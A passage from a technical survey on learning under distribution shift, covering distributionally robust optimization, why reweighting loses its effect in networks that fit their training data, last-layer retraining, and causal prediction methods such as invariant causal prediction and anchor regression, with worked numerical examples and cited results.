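The simplest limit is w ≤ 1/α. No example can then count more than 1/α times as much as in training, so the worst distribution in the set is the fraction α of the population with the highest losses. The average loss of that fraction is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). The chi-squared ball instead requires E_P[(w − 1)²] ≤ r, which is the same as E_P[w²] ≤ 1 + r. (E_P[w²] is the number that sets the effective sample size in importance weighting.)

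Searching through all distributions in a ball would be hopeless, but Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use a dual form in which the only extra unknown is a single number η:

- CVaR = min over η of { η + E_P[(L − η)₊] / α }
- Chi-squared worst case = min over η of { η + √(1 + r) × √(E_P[(L − η)₊²]) }

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. Examples with losses below η therefore add nothing, so DRO concentrates on the hard examples, whose losses are above η. CVaR weights these equally, while the chi-squared version weights each in proportion to how far its loss exceeds η.

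In an example with ten records and α = 0.2, eight records have a loss of 0.1, one has a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3.

| Method | Weight on each of the eight | Weight on the record with loss 1 | Weight on the record with loss 3 | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.48 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.00 |
| Chi-squared, r = 4 | 0.14 | 2.2 | 6.7 | 2.24 |
| Chi-squared, r = 16 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.00 |

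These sets can protect groups that nobody has identified. A group that makes up at least a fraction α of the population has a density ratio w of at most 1/α, so its risk is at most the CVaR. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proved a similar result for the chi-squared ball with r = (1/α − 1)², which is 16 in the table and 361 for a 5% group. A smaller radius of 1/α − 1 is enough, because the bound on w also keeps E_P[w²] at or below 1/α. This radius is 4 in the table and 19 for a 5% group.

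They were concerned about a shift that the model itself causes. Users whom a system serves badly may stop using it, which leaves less data about them for the next round of training. In their simulation, two groups of users start out equal in size, and the model is equally accurate for both. Small random differences then grow until one group has almost disappeared after 500 rounds of ERM.

Duchi and Namkoong tested the divergence approach on simulated concept shift. They trained linear classifiers on 100 examples and rotated the true boundary between the classes in the test data. ERM had the lowest average loss when there was no rotation, but the most robust version of the divergence approach had the lowest average loss under large rotations.

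They also worked out how much data DRO requires. With a chi-squared ball, the fitted predictor's worst-case risk approaches the lowest possible at a rate of about 1/√n, as in ordinary learning. For a wider ball, in which the penalty on a large density ratio w grows like w^1.5 instead of w², the rate falls to about n^(−1/3), so halving the gap takes eight times as much data. In a well-specified linear regression with symmetric, single-peaked noise, DRO and least squares estimate the same parameters, so DRO has no benefit in the limit and its estimate may be noisier.

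### Inputs that never occurred in training

A divergence ball contains only reweighted versions of P. If an input has zero probability under P, the common divergences exclude any Q in which it occurs, however large the radius. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports an example of how this can affect accuracy. On Waterbirds, CVaR training reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% when 95% of training images had the matching background, and 58.0% when all of them did.

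Wasserstein balls can include distributions over new inputs. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Inputs uniform on [0, 1] become uniform on [1, 2] if every point moves by 1, so the distance is 1, even though the two distributions don't overlap.

In the red pixel example, repainting one pixel moves a photograph only a short distance, so even a small Wasserstein ball includes distributions with yellow-pixel images, on which the XOR rule fails. But this depends on how one measures distance. Pixel distance would help little on Waterbirds, because replacing the background of a bird photograph changes more pixels than replacing the bird.

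If the loss of f changes by at most L for each unit of distance between data points, its risk under any distribution in a Wasserstein ball of radius r around P is at most R_P(f) + Lr. Wasserstein DRO therefore favours predictors whose loss changes slowly as the data change, much as a penalty on large coefficients does.

Wasserstein balls also suit finite samples better. When P is continuous, a Kullback–Leibler ball around the observed records contains only distributions over those exact records, so it cannot contain P. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) explains that a Wasserstein ball contains P with high probability if its radius is large enough. In numerical tests, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) found the worst cases in Wasserstein balls more realistic than those in divergence balls.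 However, Duchi and Namkoong note that optimising over a Wasserstein ball is computationally tractable only in restrictive cases.

### Choosing the radius

Training data cannot reveal how far away the test distribution will be. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, show what the choice involves for a Wasserstein ball. Their bound on the excess risk under Q has three parts:

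- L times the distance from Q to the nearest distribution in the ball;
- a penalty for caution, which grows with the radius r;
- statistical error and other terms that do not depend on r.

At r = 0, the first part is L times the distance between P and Q, as in the bound for ERM. It shrinks as r grows and is zero once the ball contains Q. Increasing r further only adds to the penalty, so the best r depends on the distance between P and Q.

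They also compare DRO with robust satisficing, in which the modeller sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius and limits how fast the loss can rise above it as the distribution moves away. DRO is better when the modeller knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can be better when the modeller knows the direction but badly underestimates the size.

Some methods use variation within the available data to choose the radius. Duchi and Namkoong sort the training examples by label value, divide them into five groups, and choose the radius with the lowest loss on the worst group's held-out examples. If they have a small extra dataset from a group that is harder than average, they use that instead. They describe both methods as heuristics and consider how to choose the radius in general an open question.

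Recent work calibrates the set more directly. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) solves the problem for each candidate radius, then checks how often the computed worst-case loss is at least as large as the average loss on fixed batches of data. It uses this frequency, rather than validation loss, to choose the radius. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) lets the radius vary with current conditions. It trains a model to predict a high quantile of its own forecast error, so the set widens when the next outcome is hard to predict. A penalty on size keeps the radius from growing needlessly. Both rely on past data containing the kind of change that will occur in deployment.

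When several source distributions are available, the set can be built from them. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a new hospital that has to plan using records from similar ones. The method represents each source as a point in a kernel space and encloses the points in a ball, with one parameter to control how conservative the set is. Mixtures of the sources offer no such control. Intersecting Wasserstein balls around each source can make the set smaller, but each radius must be known in advance, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of sources. The kernel method also gives a probabilistic guarantee for an unseen distribution drawn from the same population of distributions as the sources. In tests on inventory ordering and investment portfolios, it did better than the alternatives.

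### Sets that are too wide

Minimising the worst-case risk over a large set of distributions can give a predictor that is inaccurate for every group. Suppose 95% of patients stay in hospital for about 2 days and 5% for about 12 days, with the same normal noise in both groups, and a model must predict one number for everyone. Least squares predicts the average, 2.5 days. Duchi and Namkoong show that as α goes to zero and the set grows, the CVaR prediction approaches the midpoint of the two groups, 7 days, which is five days off for a typical patient in either group.

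In classification, a wide divergence ball can be useless for a different reason. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that with the 0–1 loss, worst-case risk over such a ball ranks classifiers in the same order as average risk, until the worst-case risk reaches 100%. CVaR does the same. Suppose α = 5%. Model A misdiagnoses 3.9% of all patients, so its worst 5% include all its mistakes and have an error rate of 78%. Model B misdiagnoses 6.2%, so its worst 5% are all mistakes. Minimising CVaR therefore selects A, as ERM does. The rankings agree because the ball allows extra weight on any patients, so the worst case always puts that weight on the misdiagnosed ones.

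In practice, classifiers are trained on a continuous loss that also measures how confident a wrong answer is. Hu and colleagues show that, with such a loss, DRO still gives the best classifier for P if the model class contains every function and data are unlimited. With a limited class, a binary classifier trained by DRO behaves like one trained by ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. This can change the classifier, but the change is not tailored to any particular shift.

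One response is to restrict the structure of the shift so that the weights may change between groups of examples but not within them. Group DRO takes this approach, with an uncertainty set that allows large shifts but only in a few directions.

Minimising the worst-group error can be too cautious even with only a few groups. If a third group had an error of 45% under both A and B, perhaps because its diagnoses are unreliable, the worst-group error would be 45% for both models, and this criterion would give no reason to prefer B. The maximin method of Meinshausen and Bühlmann instead maximises the variance that a linear model explains in the worst group, so noise that no model could predict doesn't count against the model.

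### Mislabelled examples

A model that has learned the right relation has a high loss on a wrongly labelled example, so DRO gives that example extra weight. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) traced much of the method's poor performance on real data to this. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, both CVaR and chi-squared DRO were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. Both became accurate and stable once the 1,000 training examples that ERM fitted worst, out of 5,049, were removed. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made both DRO methods unstable again but barely affected ERM. The label-flipping test is the clearer evidence, because removing the worst-fitted examples also removes some that are correct but hard.

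Their remedy, DORO, drops the small fraction ε of records with the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. In the ten-record example, dropping one record would remove the loss of 3, which had 50% to 100% of the total weight. The next table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
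| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

However, trimming cannot distinguish a wrong label from a rare patient. The smallest group in the CelebA experiment made up about 0.8% of the data, so dropping 1% of examples could in principle remove the whole group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) notes that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even to estimate a mean from contaminated data.

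A milder option than dropping examples is to cap their weights. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues, 2023) does this with a Kullback–Leibler ball. Adding it to an existing method raised accuracy by 0.7 points on DomainBed, a collection of image tasks in which the test domain does not appear in training.

### Missing group labels

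CVaR and chi-squared DRO need no group labels for training, but their gains tend to be smaller than group DRO's. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compared methods on five tabular datasets. Chi-squared DRO had an average worst-group score of 47.8%, compared with 44.7% for a neural network trained by ERM, but its mean score was about two points lower. CVaR reached 45.6% on the worst group. XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method not designed for robustness, reached 46.0% and had a higher mean score than the other three.

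Another approach is to guess the groups. GEORGE, a baseline in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026), clusters an ERM network's learned features and then runs group DRO on the clusters. It can help only if those features separate the groups that matter. JTT trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. In the results collected in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, 5 to 8 points below group DRO's.

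JTT still used group labels in the validation data to choose its settings, and so did Zhai and colleagues. They tried several ways of choosing a model without group labels and found none satisfactory. Knowing the size of the smallest group did not help much, since the best values of α on CelebA were far larger than that group's true share of 0.8%.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic in *Change is Hard*. After training over 10,000 models, they found that choosing the model with the highest worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels, was surprisingly effective. But a model can be accurate on a class overall and still do badly on a group within it, such as blond men among the blond people in CelebA. *Gradient Extrapolation for Debiased Representation Learning* (2025) used the same rule and reports a significant drop in worst-group accuracy on CelebA compared with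 choosing models using group labels, and a smaller drop on Waterbirds.

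## Why reweighting loses its effect in networks that fit their training data

Importance weighting and DRO both change how much each training example counts. In a misspecified model, this moves errors from some inputs to others. A large network can often fit every training example, which leaves no errors to move. If every loss is zero, the weighted average is zero whatever the weights are.

### An effect that fades

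Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained an image classifier on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs. Training lasted 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, with nine random starts for each.

Early in training, the share of test images that a network labelled "dog" depended strongly on the weights. The effect then faded, and by the end most weightings gave results indistinguishable from equal weights. The networks even tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of the random starts within a single weighting. (This comparison slightly favours the weightings, because each one's label was a majority vote over nine runs.)

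The effect of the weights faded slowly. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so in ordinary use the weights may still have an effect, but its size depends on when training stops.

The weights may have had little effect because a flexible network can represent the true difference between cats and dogs, which leaves the weights nothing to correct. To test this, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class, so that no sensible rule could get every label right. The network fitted the wrong labels too, and the weights still made little difference.

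L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters, restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why batch normalisation helped. They found the L2 result useful but puzzling, because the strength of an unrelated penalty then determines how much the importance weights matter, and the theory of importance weighting gives no guidance on how to set that strength.

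Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale, and the effect of the weights had disappeared by about epoch 230. L2 regularisation again restored some of the effect when the classes were the same size, but it made no difference when one class was much rarer, which is when people most want to use weights.

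### Why every weighting reaches the same model

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, explain the fading with a linear model, f(x) = θ·x, that has more parameters than training examples. Such a model is called overparameterised. With squared loss, each step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η Σᵢ qᵢ(t) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ,

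where η is the step size and qᵢ(t) is the weight on example i at step t. The argument has three steps:

1. Every update is a sum of multiples of the training inputs xᵢ. The weights change the multiples, but the total movement away from the starting point θ(0) always stays in the span of the inputs, which is the set of all such sums.
2. If the n inputs are linearly independent, the span has n dimensions, and fitting n examples exactly imposes n equations. Exactly one point that training can reach satisfies them all.
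3. If the training loss goes to zero, the parameters must therefore approach that point. ERM approaches it too if it starts from the same θ(0).

Suppose a linear model has three inputs and two training patients. Patient A has inputs (1, 0, 1) and a severity score of 1, and patient B has inputs (0, 1, 1) and a score of 0. Any parameters of the form (1 − c, −c, c) fit both patients exactly, but for a new patient with inputs (0, 0, 1) they predict c, which can be any number. Gradient descent that starts from zero can reach only linear combinations of the two training input vectors, and the only combination that fits both patients is (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), which predicts 1/3 for the new patient. Giving patient B a weight of 100 changes the path gradient descent takes, but it still ends at the same parameters.

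A training procedure's tendency to reach one perfect fit rather than another is called its implicit bias. Here it depends on the inputs and the starting point, but not on the weights given to the training examples.

Zhai and colleagues illustrated the theorem with six images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all reached zero training loss and converged to the same parameters. With a weak L2 penalty they still converged to the same parameters. With a penalty 100 times as strong, the training loss stayed above zero and the three models differed.

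### Why this includes most forms of DRO

The argument still holds if the weights in the update rule change at every step, so it also covers methods that choose weights during training, such as group DRO, CVaR and chi-squared DRO. These methods only reweight the training examples, so their updates stay in the same span.

The theorem assumes that the training loss reaches zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that it does if the step size is small and each weight converges to a positive value. The theorem may not apply to Wasserstein DRO, because its worst-case distribution can change the inputs, and the updates may then leave the span of the original training inputs.

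The result extends to very wide networks because their parameters barely move from their starting values during training, so each network behaves almost like a linear model whose inputs are the network's gradients at the start. For squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that the predictions of a reweighted network and an ERM network differ, in the limit of long training, by at most a constant times width^(−1/4), so making the network 16 times as wide halves the bound. The proof requires a fully connected network with a smooth activation function, output weights that start at zero, and linearly independent gradients for different training examples. The earlier conditions on step size and example weights also apply.

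A weak L2 penalty barely changes this. If a very wide network trained with the penalty still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most the order of √ε. The penalty can therefore change the predictions substantially only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data.

### Classification and the maximum margin

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, which can get close to zero but never reaches it. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its parameters always reduces the loss further. The parameters therefore grow without limit during training, and only their direction affects the classification.

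Let z be an example's score, which is positive when the classification is correct. For large z, the logistic loss is about e^(−z). A weight of 100 multiplies this loss by 100, which has the same effect as lowering z by log 100, or about 4.6. That is most of z when z is 5, but less than 1% of it when z is 500. As the scores grow, the weights stop affecting the direction of the parameters, which approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier. This is the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and it depends only on where the examples lie.

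Xu and colleagues proved this for fixed weights in 2021. Zhai and colleagues extended it to weights that change during training, as long as each settles at a positive value. Their approximation for wide networks fails here without regularisation, because the parameters no longer stay near their starting values. They showed that, with a weak L2 penalty, a wide network ends up agreeing with a maximum-margin classifier wherever that classifier's margin is large enough.

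Real training may stop long before this limit. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that linear classifiers trained on features from standard networks had not converged to the maximum-margin solution even after ten times the usual number of steps. The limit therefore cannot fully explain what happens in practice, though Byrd and Lipton's experiments show that the effect of the weights can fade within a few hundred epochs.

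The theorems do not apply to training that stops early, to penalties strong enough to worsen the fit, or to losses that shrink more slowly than the logistic loss. They may also not carry over to networks whose internal features change a lot during training, as those of most practical networks do. Sagawa and colleagues found one such exception when they trained networks on Waterbirds with standard settings. Group DRO and ERM both classified every training image correctly, but group DRO had a worst-group test accuracy of 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ERM.

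### Why the perfect fit can be a bad one

When the weights lose their effect, training often finds a perfect fit that does not work on the test distribution, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) show in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They trained networks of different widths on CelebA, with weights that gave the four groups equal importance. The narrowest network could not fit the training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. In networks wide enough to fit all the training data, the worst-group error exceeded 60%, even though the average error was lower.

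They explain this by the number of examples each kind of model has to memorise. In their simulation, 90% of the 3,000 training examples had a spurious feature that matched the label. The spurious feature had almost no noise, while the core feature, which actually determines the label, was noisy.

A model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise the 300 examples for which that feature is wrong. At the noise levels used, even the best linear rule based on the core feature gets about 16% of examples wrong, so a model that relies on the core feature has to memorise roughly 480. Memorising an example requires larger parameters, and gradient descent favours the perfect fit with the smallest parameters, so the trained model uses the spurious feature.

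Reweighting the examples does not change how many the network must memorise, but discarding some of them does. If only 300 of the 2,700 majority examples remain, a network that uses the spurious feature must still memorise 300 examples, while one that uses the core feature must memorise only about 95.

### Discarding most of the majority group

Subsampling randomly discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest one. On CelebA, this leaves 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted network, a small one trained on all the data, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. Increasing network size lowered worst-group error with subsampling but raised it with reweighting.

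Hill and colleagues found a similar contrast in 2025. When they balanced the groups with weights, or by drawing from small groups more often, worst-group accuracy fell dramatically during training on CelebA and on CivilComments, the dataset of online comments. This did not happen with subsampling. However, subsampling requires group labels for the training data, and it can lower average accuracy because it leaves so little data. Subsampling to balance only the classes is not always a good substitute. On Waterbirds, it removed many of the rare birds on mismatched backgrounds and lowered worst-group accuracy.

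### Stopping early or using a strong penalty

If a network never fits its training data perfectly, the weights continue to matter. The next table shows the group DRO results of Sagawa and colleagues for standard training and a strong penalty, and adds early stopping. Each cell gives average training accuracy, then worst-group test accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard training | Strong L2 penalty | Early stopping |
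|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 100% / 76.9% | 99.1% / 84.6% | 80.1% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | 100% / 41.1% | 95.0% / 86.7% | 87.5% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 99.3% / 66.4% | No improvement | 86.1% / 77.7% |

Early stopping alone does not explain these gains. ERM networks stopped equally early had worst-group accuracies of 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA, both lower than with full training. When an ERM network cannot fit all its training data, most of its errors are in the small groups.

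*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains why weights help early in training. In the paper's simplified network, gradient descent learns the differences between common classes first. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, learning the differences between rare classes takes about √R times as long. Weighting each class by one over the square root of its frequency makes both take the same time, but the final fit is the same as without weights.

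They saw the same pattern in a real network trained on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Without reweighting, the network separated the common digits by step 40 and the rare ones only at step 183. With reweighting, it learned all the distinctions more evenly, by about step 70. The simplified network leaves out the inputs, so it explains the speed of learning but not performance on new data. In practice, the modeller still has to choose when to stop training, usually with validation data that include the small groups.

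### Losses with a heavier tail

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute reweighting's loss of effect in classification to the logistic loss, which falls exponentially for large scores. They replace it with a loss that falls like 1/z^α for a large score z. With α = 1, a weight of 100 is equivalent to dividing z by 100, which matters just as much whether z is 5 or 500. With this loss, gradient descent on a linear model converges to a direction that depends on the weights, so longer training does not remove their effect.

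The best weights are no longer the density ratio. Wang and colleagues prove that when one class is τ times as common as the other in training but equally common in test, weights of about τ³ on the rare class can bring the test error to zero as the problem grows. If τ is 10, the rare class would get a weight of about 1,000, rather than the 10 given by the density ratio. In some cases where the larger weights bring the error to zero, the maximum-margin classifier's error stays above 1/8.

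They also trained networks past the point of perfect training accuracy on cats and dogs in a 10:1 ratio, and on 2% of CelebA. With weights, networks trained with the new loss were up to 9 percentage points more accurate than those trained with the usual one. A rival method that adjusts each class's scores was about two points better than the new loss on the cats and dogs, but only after much more tuning. Early stopping further improved accuracy with both losses, so the new loss does not fully replace early stopping.

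### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background of a photograph may still have learned to recognise the bird. Last-layer retraining makes use of this. The modeller trains a network by ERM, freezes everything except the final linear layer, and refits that layer on a small set of held-out examples. In the original version, deep feature reweighting, this set contains equal numbers from each group, and only these examples need group labels.

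*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) described last-layer retraining as the state of the art for group robustness. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) report more mixed results in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. Deep feature reweighting was the best of 22 methods on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 87.8%. In Yang and colleagues' published results, it was also the best on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Bell and colleagues found that spurious correlations are not the main difficulty in NICO++, which may be why a method designed to correct them did badly there.

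Some earlier work found that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples in each set. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, so the improvement comes mainly from the balance of the data rather than from retraining itself. They also note that retraining cannot help unless ERM has already learned the core features, and that nobody has a good theoretical explanation of why it does.

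Weights can work in the last layer, because it often has too few parameters to fit all the held-out examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the weight that equalises the error rates of two classes, assuming squared loss and normally distributed features. If π is the share of the rare class and δ is the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples, the weight on the rare class should be

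(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ).

The first term is the usual weight, the ratio of class sizes. With π = 0.2 and five examples per feature, the usual weight is 4 but the formula gives 7. If the class means are four standard deviations apart, a weight of 7 gives an error of about 5.5% in each class, compared with 9.1% when the modeller subsamples the common class instead.

Hill and colleagues found the opposite on CelebA, where retraining on a subsampled set consistently did better than retraining with weights. They used the plain ratio of sizes as the weight, which is too small according to this formula and may explain part of the disagreement. In image experiments, Stromberg and colleagues found that smaller retraining sets did need larger weights, as predicted. But they had to estimate how many features the network used, and the formula did not always give the best weight.

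The formula works only if δ, the number of features per retraining example, is less than 2π, where π is the rare class's share of the examples. If that share is 5%, the retraining set needs more than ten examples per feature. With fewer, the rare class has a higher error rate than the common class whatever the weight.

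## Predicting from causes

Causal prediction restricts which features a model may use, whereas importance weighting and most forms of DRO reweight the training examples. The idea is that a label's relation to its causes often holds under changes that break its relation to everything else.

### Why causes might give stable predictions

A structural causal model has one equation per variable, which sets the variable's value from its direct causes and random noise. An intervention is an outside change to one or more of these equations. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) builds on a well-known property of such models. If an intervention leaves the label's equation unchanged, the distribution of the label given all its direct causes stays the same, whatever happens to the other variables.

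Suppose X1 is a miner's exposure to dust, Y is lung damage, and X2 is the dose of a sedative that doctors prescribe according to the damage. Measured from their averages in the training hospital, they follow

- X1 = U1
- Y = X1 + U2
- X2 = cY + U3

where U1, U2 and U3 are independent normal noise with variance 1, and c describes the hospital's prescribing policy. In the training hospital c is 1, so patients with more damage get more of the drug.

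Regression on the cause alone gives the predictor X1, with a risk of 1. Regression on both features gives (X1 + X2)/2, with a risk of 0.5. The risk is lower because the dose carries information about the damage that exposure does not, so ERM will use the dose.

But sedatives can slow breathing, so another hospital may give smaller doses to the patients with the worst lungs. The two-feature predictor's risk there is [(1 − c)² + (2 − c)² + 1]/4.

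| Prescribing policy c in test | Risk using cause and effect | Risk using the cause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| −5 | 21.5 | 1 |

The first risk grows without limit as c moves away from its training value, while the second never changes. Still, the dose is worth using whenever c lies between about 0.38 and 2.62.

A change in the distribution of exposure would be covariate shift, which is harmless here because both regressions are well-specified. A change in c is concept shift for the regression on both features, but not for the regression on exposure alone.

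*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) describes causal prediction as a kind of DRO. In a linear model, the causal coefficients minimise the worst-case risk over all interventions, however strong, on variables other than the label. As with other wide uncertainty sets, this protection raises the risk when the shift is mild.

The argument requires the features to include all the direct causes. If smoking also damages lungs and the second hospital's patients smoke more, they will have more damage at every level of exposure, so a model that uses exposure alone will be wrong. In some prediction problems, none of the features is a cause. In the pneumonia example, low oxygen and the inflammation protein are both effects of the disease, so a model restricted to causes could use neither.

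### Invariant causal prediction

Often nobody knows which features are causes. Peters and colleagues use differences between domains to find out. If the relation between the label and a set of features changes from one domain to another, that set cannot be the full set of direct causes. Their procedure, invariant causal prediction, has three steps:

1. List every subset of the features, including the empty set.
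2. For each subset, test at significance level α whether a single regression fits all domains, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals (the differences between labels and predictions).
3. Keep only the features that appear in every subset that passes.

A faster version fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every domain.

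The next table shows the results of applying the procedure to two hospitals from the dust example, assuming enough data for the tests to make no mistakes. The second hospital may have patients with higher average exposure, a prescribing policy of c = −1, or both.

| What differs between the hospitals | Subsets that pass | Features kept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All four | None |
| Prescribing only | Empty set, {X1} | None |
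| Exposure only | {X1}, {X1, X2} | X1 |
| Both | {X1} | X1 |

In the second row, lung damage has the same distribution at both hospitals because prescribing does not affect it. The empty set therefore passes, so no feature belongs to every subset that passes. Even a large change in an effect of the label may not help identify the label's causes.

Peters and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every feature the procedure keeps is a true cause. This holds because the true set of causes passes its test with probability at least 1 − α, and when it does, step 3 keeps only features in that set. The modeller need not know which variables the interventions affected, but must assume that no intervention changed the label's equation. The basic version also assumes that no hidden variable influences both the label and its causes.

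This guarantee limits false discoveries, but the procedure can satisfy it by selecting no variables. With a single domain, the empty set is always invariant, so the procedure identifies no causes. The same happens when the domains are too similar, or the data too limited, to reject the wrong subsets.

With unlimited data, adding domains may enlarge the set of causes that can be identified and never shrinks it. In linear models with normal noise, a separate intervention on each feature is enough to identify all the causes. With 20 features, that could mean 20 domains besides the original one. However, a single extra domain is enough if it randomly disturbs all the features at once.

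Finding only some of the causes is safe for causal inference but not for prediction, because a model that uses only some of them need not be stable. The search also takes a lot of computation, since twenty features have about a million subsets and thirty have about a billion. Peters and colleagues therefore suggest discarding irrelevant features first.

### Anchor regression

The causal predictor protects against shifts of any size, but most real shifts are limited. Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose a compromise between the causal predictor and least squares. They use an anchor, a variable that helps explain why the data vary and that no other variable in the model influences, such as which hospital a patient came from.

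For hospitals as anchors, let rᵢ be the residual for patient i, r̄ₑ the average residual in hospital e, and nₑ the number of patients there. Anchor regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σᵢ rᵢ² + (γ − 1) Σₑ nₑ r̄ₑ².

The first sum is the ordinary least-squares objective, and the second penalises predictions that are too high on average in some hospitals and too low in others. The penalty disappears when γ = 1. As γ grows, the solution approaches that of instrumental-variables regression, a standard method in economics. That method recovers the causal coefficients if the anchor affects the label only through the features and shifts them in enough different ways.

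If the data come from a linear structural model, possibly with hidden variables, then with unlimited data the objective divided by the sample size equals the worst-case risk over a set of shifts. These shifts are in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data, and are up to √γ times as large. Formally, if A is the anchor and M is the matrix of its direct effects on the variables, the set contains every shift v for which γM E[AAᵀ]Mᵀ − vvᵀ has no negative eigenvalues.

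An example that Rothenhäusler and colleagues give has one feature X and a hidden confounder H, which is an unrecorded variable that influences both X and Y:

- X = A + H + noise
- Y = X + 2H + noise

The two training domains are equally common, with A = 1 in one and A = −1 in the other. H and both noise terms have variance 1. Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1, but least squares gives a coefficient of 5/3 because X tends to be high when H is high. The next table gives the risk in training and in new domains where A takes larger values.

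| Predictor | Coefficient | Training | A = 1.8 | A = 2.24 | A = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.67 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With γ = 5, anchor regression minimises the worst-case risk for shifts up to √5, or about 2.24. Of these three predictors, it has the lowest risk for shifts between about 1.5 and 3.5. The modeller must choose γ without knowing how large the next shift will be, just as with the radius in DRO.

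The direction of the shift matters too. If A is 0 in a new domain but H rises by 2, the causal predictor has a risk of 21, anchor regression 15.8 and least squares 10.3. Anchor regression does worse than least squares here because the training domains differed only in A's effect on X. It can protect against shifts in a hidden variable if the training domains also differ in that variable. In a simulation of such shifts, Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that the causal predictor did worse than least squares at every size of shift, while anchor regression did best for medium and large ones.

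In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), Londschien, Burger and colleagues applied the method to data from 400,000 patients in nine intensive-care databases from the United States, Europe and China. They predicted circulatory failure, kidney injury and two blood measurements, using linear models and a new version based on decision trees. The anchor penalty improved performance on new databases, particularly those least like the training data. The theory suggests this pattern, since the protection makes up for the accuracy it sacrifices only when the shift is large. However, the theoretical guarantee does not cover the tree-based version.

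### Causal features on 16 real tasks

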